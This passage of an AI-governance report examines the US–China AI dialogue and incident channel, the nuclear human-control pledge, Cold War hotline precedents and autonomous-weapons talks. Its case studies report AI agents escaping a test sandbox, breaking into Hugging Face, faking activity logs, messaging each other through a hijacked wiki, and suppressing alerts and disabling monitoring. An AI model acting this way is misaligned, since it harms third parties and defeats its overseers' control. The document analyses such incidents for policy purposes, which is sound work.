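| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" (SI) to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted, but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could matter if officials ever write rules for the channel. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that no "SI incident" has happened yet.

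Both texts call the November exchange the "next" one. The first is presumably the New York talks, since China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes AI discussions during the trade consultations there.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It isn't clear that the dialogue has met. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department responsible, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.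 China's public summary listed neither topic. A week later the governments still hadn't announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (quoted in BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). If that conversation counts as the November exchange, the governments kept to their timetable. There is no public sign of a separate session between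 officials, and the two presidents are unlikely to have compared testing methods themselves.

The channel doesn't appear to be working yet either. In mid-November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, and neither has announced that it is open.

American and Chinese officials had already met once to discuss AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The new dialogue has a somewhat better chance of becoming regular because the presidents keep meeting, and their fourth summit of the year is due in Miami in mid-December. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed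 this among the things that could strain the improved relationship.

### The sentence about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so China's agreement was new.

The sentence resembles a red line because it concerns one identifiable act, makes no exception for cases where AI would decide faster or better, and comes from two governments that own the weapons. No other limit on AI has all of these features and the backing of both countries.

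The limit is still very narrow. A government could let AI interpret radar data, estimate whether an attack is under way and recommend a response, as long as a person makes the final decision. If that person has six minutes and no other source of information, they may have little real control. The 2022 commitment was stronger because it covered actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision as well as the decision itself. The Lima sentence appeared in meeting summaries rather than a signed agreement, and it provides for no inspection. Inspection is unlikely to be added, because few states would let a rival examine their nuclear command systems.

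The principle seems to have survived Biden's departure from office. On 20 November 2026 Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Launching a nuclear weapon is surely a major military action, so this agreement would include the 2024 commitment and go well beyond it. However, the account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) comes from one official's television interview. The Chinese report of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but nothing about military decisions.

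American policy also gives some reason for caution about the wider promise. In June, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. Tanner and colleagues note that it also directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum is compatible with keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but it shows that the government wants to set its own limits on military AI and remain free to change them.

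### What an incident channel can and can't do

An incident channel is useful when one government can see that something is wrong but can't tell why. If an AI agent running in an American data centre broke into a Chinese company's computers, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. US officials could use the channel to quickly tell them that the agent had escaped from a test and which network addresses to block.

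The channel wouldn't stop the agent or restrict its developer. It also wouldn't prove that the message was true. A government might say "our AI did it by accident" after a deliberate attack, so an alert has to contain something the other side can check.

The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 had the same limits and was still valuable. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, some messages between the leaders had taken many hours to arrive. The two governments signed a memorandum that required each to ensure "prompt delivery" of messages to its own leader. An annex specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end. The hotline carried text rather than speech, which gave both sides a written record and time to translate and think. Operators tested it every hour.

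In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*. When American aircraft flew towards the ship, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the aircraft were going to investigate. Soviet forces in the area could watch where the aircraft went, so the leadership didn't have to rely on his word alone.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by changing how the American and Soviet navies operated. Their warships had been following each other at close range, and some had collided. The agreement banned simulated attacks on each other's ships, set common signals, and required several days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies ran it themselves and met privately every year to review incidents. The agreement left out larger disputes, such as where warships had a right to sail, which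 is probably one reason it outlasted the Soviet Union.

| Design feature | 1963 hotline | 1972 agreement | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles messages | Operators on constant duty, who pass them to the leader | The two navies, including their attachés | Not announced |
| When to use it | In an emergency, as leaders see fit | Before dangerous exercises and after incidents | After a "serious incident", undefined |
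| Conduct it forbids | None | Simulated attacks and other dangerous manoeuvres | None |
| How the parties maintain it | Hourly tests | Yearly meetings | Possibly through the dialogue |

The United States and China already know that having a hotline doesn't ensure communication in a crisis. Their militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In September, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum may help if it sets an expectation that each side will answer the other's calls.

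### What the two governments haven't defined

EconoTimes found that public statements don't specify who would staff the AI channel, which incidents qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. An agreement that worked would need to settle at least these points:

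- **What counts as an incident.** It could mean only actual damage, or also a break-in that harmed nobody, or a test in which a model tried to escape. When its model entered Australia's health statistics service, OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, and reasonable officials could disagree about whether to report a similar case to China.
- **Whose incident it is.** Bessent referred to incidents involving a government's own models. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack American hospitals, China may know nothing about it.
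- **Who must tell the government.** A government can only pass on what it knows, and the reporting rules in California and New York leave out most cases in which nobody is hurt.
- **How quickly a warning must follow.** Bessent spoke of swift notification. AI agents can copy data and move between computers in minutes, so a deadline of several days would often be too late.
- **What the recipient may do with the message.** If a warning reveals a flaw in widely used software, the recipient could repair its own systems or exploit the flaw elsewhere.

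The lack of a deadline is usually the easiest gap to close in any such system, since the parties only have to agree on a number. The last gap is much harder, because the sender has to trust a rival with information that might be useful for espionage. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow whom EconoTimes also cites, suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could hinder even those.

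### Two views of who should make the rules

Three days before the summit ended, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would take no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and that he meant to promote the technology, not hold it back, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In Shenzhen he repeated that he opposed strong regulation and wouldn't allow it.

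This is more consistent with the bilateral agreement than it looks. The Trump administration objects to giving international institutions power over American companies, and a warning from China would not give them that power. The administration also talks directly to the government whose developers compete most closely with American ones. Bessent said US companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but he insisted that competition had no bearing on the need for human involvement in major military operations.

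China presents itself as the defender of global rules. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry favours a central role for the UN and a fair system of AI governance, and says it is willing to keep talking to the United States. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked in November about an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries, the ministry called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to "closed" groups and ideological divisions.

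China has practical reasons for this position as well as principled ones. American chip controls restrict its developers, and it gets more sympathy from developing countries at the UN than in US-led groups. Supporting a UN process also commits China to little as long as the UN cannot inspect Chinese companies.

Premier Li Qiang proposed China's own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, and Chinese officials plan to base it in Shanghai. They describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it may do more to spread Chinese technology and standards than to restrain frontier models. It could be compatible with a central role for the UN, but other governments have reason to ask which body China would want to make the rules.

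Trump has claimed that the two countries' views are closer than this. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi instead spoke in Washington of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Neither leader has offered to slow his own country's developers.

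### Which prohibitions could both accept?

A fuller version of the nuclear commitment is the most promising candidate. The two presidents could sign a text that requires a person to authorise every launch and rules out any system that would fire automatically if it lost contact with the leadership. Neither country would have to give up anything it is known to want. The two countries could then ask Russia and the other nuclear states to join.

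A ban on AI helping private individuals make biological weapons also looks feasible. Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and an engineered epidemic would threaten both. In September 2025 Trump proposed using AI to help verify the convention, and China has long supported a binding verification system. The obstacle is getting domestic developers to comply. American federal policy relies on voluntary cooperation, and Chinese developers often publish model weights, which lets users remove the safeguards.

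An agreement on cyberattacks would be more difficult. Both governments conduct cyber operations and would want to keep using AI for them, so a general ban would be hard to believe. Each might agree not to let AI agents attack the other's nuclear command systems, because a mistake there could start a war. Neither could easily verify the other's compliance, but both would have a strong interest in complying.

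A limit on recursive self-improvement is probably out of reach for now. It would restrain the companies both governments rely on to win the competition, and neither government could be confident of detecting a violation inside the other's data centres.

### The five questions

1. Whom do the agreements bind? The two governments, politically but not legally. No company has accepted any duty under them.

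2. What must they do? Hold talks and set up a channel. Nothing published requires either government to send a particular warning. Under the 2024 statement, they must also keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

3. Who can check? Each government knows whether the other attends meetings and answers messages. Neither can see an incident that the other conceals, and neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system.

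4. What follows a breach? There is no agreed penalty. If one side discovered that the other had hidden a serious incident, it would have good reason to doubt the next warning, which might be the one that mattered.

5. How easily can a party withdraw? It can simply stop scheduling meetings. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks with the United States and suspended talks on climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A dispute that has nothing to do with AI could end the new dialogue in the same way.

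## How would these measures perform in three concrete cases?

One of the incidents these measures are meant to address has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other two cases are hypothetical. In one, a developer publishes a model that helps people make biological weapons. In the other, a company uses an unreleased model to automate its own AI research.

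A measure prevents harm if it stops the event from happening, and slows harm if it makes the event take more time or effort. It detects harm if someone who can act finds out in time. Many measures only record harm, leaving an account of it for later.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They got into five customers' datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models on its site.

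The facts came out over four months.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in, but it didn't know whose |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were running on its models |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also got into accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR | Separate reports on the attack and the agents' behaviour |
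| 5 September | OpenAI, after outside researchers found it | Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times |

Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company also informed law enforcement. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out, though in both Hugging Face acted first. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later.

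California's SB 53 was already in force, but it didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody was hurt and that the law excludes safety evaluations. A state emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. A model that deceives its developer can trigger a report in California, but not during an evaluation. The exemption presumably exists so that companies needn't report every bad test result, but in July it also covered a test that had reached another company's servers.

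It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident in the EU. The duty to report serious incidents applies once a developer has put a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that it didn't intend to release. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI called only the other model "pre-release". The harm must also be serious. DLA Piper (2025) lists serious harm to property among the kinds that count, but access to five datasets may not be enough. In any case, the Commission couldn't yet enforce the duty in July, and the unit that took on this work in August had 36 people, The Next Web reported.

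OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the German wiki, which its agents had used for two months to pass messages to one another. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly.

Officials with no right to a report had to ask for information. OpenAI told reporters that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. But on 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a cybersecurity subcommittee were still requesting a briefing, in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. Fifteen states later demanded more openness from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. By OpenAI's account this is wrong, which matters because European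 reporting duties depend on release.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, so they could describe what the agents did but not why the company had failed to stop them. They also looked only at 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

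### What a shared reporting system would have changed

A reporting system would have done very little during the attack. OpenAI apparently didn't know there was anything to report, and most legal deadlines are longer than the two and a half days the attack lasted. A reporting system also wouldn't have brought out the basic facts much sooner. OpenAI published them about a week after the attack ended, well within the 15 days California allows for incidents its law does cover.

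It could have helped more in May and June. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report its first signs of trouble to an office that developers and hosting companies also used. The office could have asked whether OpenAI had stopped the tests, and warned companies like Hugging Face to watch for agents behaving similarly. This might have prevented the attack. Even if the attack had still happened, when Hugging Face found agents on its servers, it could have asked the office to have every developer check its logs.

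Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), filed by advocacy groups against five AI companies, lists incidents ranging from unauthorised access to an Australian health database to a false report to the police in Philadelphia. California can pass the reports it receives to the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But no rule would then require Washington to warn Australia, and even the new channel with China has no agreed definition of an incident.

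Much would depend on what companies had to report. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the earlier warning, the wiki incident, in which the agents stole nothing.

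A system that relies on developers also fails when they don't notice an incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or a regulator, revealed the wiki. Any office would therefore need to accept reports from victims and researchers. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but only those that meet the law's definition.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and refused to give investigators full information. OpenAI had told the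 state about more than 80 losses of control in testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported OpenAI's spokesperson's reply that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The objection to being singled out is partly fair, given what Anthropic and Meta disclosed. But the claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what OpenAI itself said and knew, so other companies' failures are no defence to it. No court has yet ruled on any of these points.

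The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, although a different count could make it much higher. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the fine, because it could prevent another attack. So far the lawsuit has mainly improved the record of what happened. The figure of 80 came from a formal investigation, not a reporting requirement. Bonta's office served a subpoena in that investigation on 30 September (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)).

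State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An audit might have found the weak test environment, but nobody can know whether one would have happened before July.

### An open model that helps people make weapons

Suppose a Chinese developer finishes training a model in March 2027 and plans to publish its weights in April. The model gives people with only basic training in biology substantial help in producing a known pathogen. The developer has signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Declaration.

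Developers get their first chance to prevent harm before training, when they choose the data. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the improvement over that model. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

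This is good evidence that a developer competing on performance will sometimes give up a dangerous ability voluntarily. It is weaker evidence that doing so makes a model safe, since 81% is still a high score. Removing material on pathogens might work better, because ordinary users need it less than they need the programming skills that also help hackers. Removing material is also harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Anyone with the weights can strip out refusals fairly easily, but to restore missing knowledge they would have to find the material and train the model on it.

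If the developer doesn't filter its data, others have about a month to prevent the release. China's government has the most power to do so, but its existing rules focus on content and public services, so officials might never test whether the model can help with weapons. If the developer planned to offer the model in Europe, the EU's AI Office could demand an evaluation and require the developer to reduce the risk. The institutes' network has no Chinese member and no right to see the model. American officials who heard about the model could use the channel to Beijing, but neither government has agreed to treat a bad test result as an incident.

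Prevention gets much harder once the developer publishes the weights. Suppose 20,000 people download them on the first day. Hosting sites could take the files down that evening, which would slow the spread but leave those copies in use. The British and American institutes could now download the model and might confirm the danger within a week, but by then no government could recall the copies. The Commission could fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model, and the UN's Scientific Panel could write a brief. The shutdown mechanism that the Paris signatories promised couldn't reach these copies even if this developer had one.

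The most useful measure at this stage is screening gene-synthesis customers and orders. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a state law, enacted in September 2026, that requires gene-synthesis companies to verify their customers' identities and check the genetic material they send out. Someone with expert advice from a model still needs materials, so a company that refuses a suspicious order can prevent an attack whichever model gave the advice. One state's law leaves gaps, and governments that discovered a dangerous open model would do well to spend their first week extending such checks.

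A general ban on publishing weights would prevent this case, but it would also deprive defenders of useful models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own computers. A narrower rule, requiring developers to test models for help with biological weapons before publishing their weights, would have left Hugging Face free to do that.

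### A company automates its own research

The third case begins in January 2027, when a large Californian company starts using an unreleased model for its own AI research. At first the model's agents write code and run experiments that people have chosen. By June they choose most of the experiments, and by October they are designing the next model while a few managers approve the results. The company has no plans to sell the model. Nobody has been hurt, and nothing obviously goes wrong on any single day.

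At first, the company's own framework is the main protection. If the framework has a threshold for automated research, the company might slow down or add safeguards when it judges that it has reached that threshold. Of the laws in force or about to take effect, only California's and New York's clearly cover this kind of internal use.

Their main tool is the company's regular summary of its internal risk assessments. California sets a three-month interval, but according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), a company can instead specify "another reasonable schedule." A company could perhaps propose every six months, and in that time the agents in this case would go from running experiments to choosing them. Because the summaries are confidential, other developers and foreign governments would learn nothing from them. The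 summaries could help officials detect the problem, but only if the company assesses the risk honestly and an official who understands the summary has the power to act. California's officials lack that power for now.

During the spring and summer, the company relies on its own monitoring, which may fail as the agents improve. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. SB 53 would require a report if agents did this outside an evaluation and made a catastrophe materially more likely, but someone would first have to notice that the alerts had stopped.

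Employees may be a better source than software. By August 2026, more than 1,000 people at AI companies had asked the US government for a way to slow the AI race, so some are willing to speak up. California's whistleblower protections would help them. If the company had signed the Paris Declaration, its shutdown mechanism could also slow or stop the work, but only if managers chose to use it. The American institute could test the model only if the company offered it.

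If the company later released the new model, the AI Office and the safety institutes could examine what it can do, but they would see very little of the automated research that produced it. If the company instead kept the model for its next round of research, they might not see the model either. The UN and the American–Chinese dialogue would have even less information, because neither gives anyone access to a company's internal work.

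California may eventually go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) sets out recommendations for independent testing at every stage of training and development, and for powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. These are the only government proposals in this case that could prevent the harm. They are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January.

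The cap would also need a careful definition. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input", and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) similarly describes AI that fully automates AI research. The company in this case could argue that it meets neither description because its managers still approve every design. A cap would work better if it depended on what people actually review, such as whether someone who understands an experiment has checked it before the agents build on it.

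### What the cases have in common

The table shows what each measure did in the first case and could do in the other two. "Nothing" means the measure didn't exist at the time or doesn't cover the case.

| Measure | Hugging Face break-in | Open model | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Failed to prevent it | Could prevent release, if the developer has one | Could slow it |
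| Safety institutes | Detected models' growing hacking ability, but not the escape | Detect the danger, probably after release | Detect it only if the company offers the model |
| EU AI Act | Recorded the earlier wiki incident | Could prevent release in Europe; afterwards mostly records | Nothing until a planned or actual sale |
| California and New York laws | No report under SB 53; a lawsuit under older laws recorded it | Slow misuse through gene-synthesis checks | May detect it through summaries or employees |
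| UN Panel and Dialogue | Recorded it | Record it | Record what the company discloses |
| Leaders' declarations | Nothing | Little, because this developer didn't sign | Could slow it, if the company signed and uses its shutdown mechanism |
| US–China channel | Nothing | Could slow misuse through earlier warnings | Nothing |

In all three cases, most of the measures start too late. Legal duties tend to begin when a company releases a model or when someone suffers serious harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company that automates its research may never release one either. Releasing an open model does trigger duties, but recall becomes practically impossible at the same moment. A duty that began with a worrying test result or a loss of control would apply earlier in every case.

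The measures also rely heavily on what developers notice and choose to share. OpenAI missed signs that outsiders found, and it set the limits of the independent investigation. If anyone could have prevented the harm, it was usually the developer or its home government. International measures could at best have passed on a warning, which someone in the right country would still have had to act on.

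Recording harm has still been useful. Within four months of the break-in, public accounts of it had helped produce a UN brief on loss of control, a lawsuit and California's proposals for stricter rules. If the third case happened today, there might be no public account of it.

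## Do partial agreements lead to treaties or replace them?

Campaigners could accept these gaps for a few years if today's measures were likely to grow into a treaty that closes them, but the historical record is mixed. Governments turned a weak agreement on the ozone layer into a much stronger one in thirty months, but the powers that agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests kept testing underground for nearly three decades. The closest precedent for AI red lines is the long negotiation over autonomous weapons, and its latest round ended on 21 November 2026 without a decision to write binding rules.

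### Two views of half-measures

People who favour partial steps point out that an AI treaty would need definitions, tests, inspectors, and officials in rival governments who are used to dealing with one another. These take years to build, but governments can start on them without agreeing to any limit. Political will tends to arrive suddenly after a disaster and fade within a year or two. If an AI catastrophe happened in 2028, negotiators without an agreed test for whether AI models can help make biological weapons might spend the first year arguing about what to measure instead of where to set the limit.

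Small steps also let a cautious government learn how risky a commitment is. A country that has exchanged incident reports for five years without losing any secrets has less reason to fear a legal duty to report.

Sceptics worry that partial agreements weaken the incentive to pursue a treaty. A leader who signs a declaration gets publicity, and then journalists and voters turn to other issues. Companies organise their work around the weak standard and then have a reason to defend it. A government that wants no treaty may even support a partial agreement because it makes a treaty look unnecessary. If the sceptics are right, a weak agreement can be worse than an open failure to agree, which at least leaves everyone aware that the problem remains.

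In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal classify an agreement by how binding it is, how precise it is, and how far the parties give someone else the power to interpret and apply it. Hard law is strong in all three respects, and an agreement that is weaker in any of them is soft to some degree. This definition of soft law is broader than the usual one and includes some treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, is binding but soft in the third respect because it has no inspectorate.

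Abbott and Snidal argue that governments often have good reasons to choose soft law. They can agree on it faster, they give up less control over their own affairs, and they can learn about a problem before committing themselves. Soft law sometimes leads to hard law, but in other cases it is the better final arrangement.

This suggests a rough way to judge whether a partial agreement is likely to harden. An agreement that governments kept soft because they didn't yet understand the problem may harden as they learn, but more meetings probably won't help if it is soft because a powerful state rejects any limit. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack, who study international law and politics, warned in 2010 that when powerful states disagree on substance, they can use soft law to undermine hard law as well as to prepare for it.

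### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Their first substantial result was a set of eleven guiding principles in 2019. All the parties accepted that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. This gave later negotiators some common ground, but the principles didn't define or prohibit autonomous weapons. They also described the convention as an appropriate place to deal with the issue, which suited governments that wanted to keep the talks where they had a veto.

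The United States launched a separate political declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than fifty countries have endorsed it. The declaration asks countries to review the legality of their weapons, test them properly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A defence ministry that follows it will probably run its AI projects more carefully, but the declaration doesn't ban any weapons. The part of the first version that most resembled a red line called for human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons. The United States removed it from the revised version, which it published in November 2023 with dozens of endorsements.

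Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In 2023 its disarmament committee voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The vote was 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in support in October 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The resolutions led to a report on governments' views and opened consultations in New York to countries outside the convention. But support has hardly changed in four years, and the United States, which voted in favour in 2023, voted against in 2025.

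The most useful partial result was a draft known as the "rolling text". In 2023 the convention's parties told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair turned these elements into the draft and revised it after each round of comments. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 46 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined them in March 2026 and four more that September. Of these 76 countries, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

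That is good evidence for the hopeful view. A government's support for a treaty means more when it has read a draft than when it doesn't know what the treaty would contain. The number of governments willing to give this more informed support grew by almost two-thirds in nine months.

The draft's success also gave opponents a specific text to weaken. In early September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards possible treaty talks. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the experts' final report heavily watered down. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the article gives the most detailed account available of what happened next.

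### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, so the convention's review conference in Geneva had to decide what should follow. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed launching negotiations. By midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority also backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted it within a year. Løvold describes how the wording changed over the following days.

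| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same plan, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
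| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia had already blocked the agenda on the Monday. According to Løvold, it reportedly objected on the last night to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the majority dropped both terms. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists the United States and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of binding rules.

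The participants disagree about what they achieved. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" when speaking to reporters, though ABC News also quotes her describing the glass as half full or half empty. In an AFP report carried by Geo News, a diplomat complained that military powers had put up many obstacles but took comfort that a protocol was still possible and that the new mandate was short. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

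The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one. Governments have moved from formulating elements of an instrument to elaborating the instrument itself, and they have a date. But that change took three years, and Russia or the United States can still veto the result in 2028. Meanwhile, armies have kept developing these weapons, and activists report that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in conflict zones.

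None of the partial results seems to have changed the positions of the governments that mattered most. The principles, the resolutions and the draft made the majority larger and better prepared, but the decision isn't up to the majority. After twelve years of discussion, the main obstacle is no longer that governments don't understand the weapons, so by Abbott and Snidal's reasoning, the agreement stayed soft for the less promising of the two reasons.

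### Ozone, nuclear tests and landmines

The ozone treaties are the best example of a weak agreement that led to a strong one. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information about the ozone layer. They set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that were damaging the layer, because the Americans and Europeans couldn't agree on what kind of limit to set. But the same conference asked the UN's environment programme to organise talks on a CFC protocol, aiming to adopt one in 1987.

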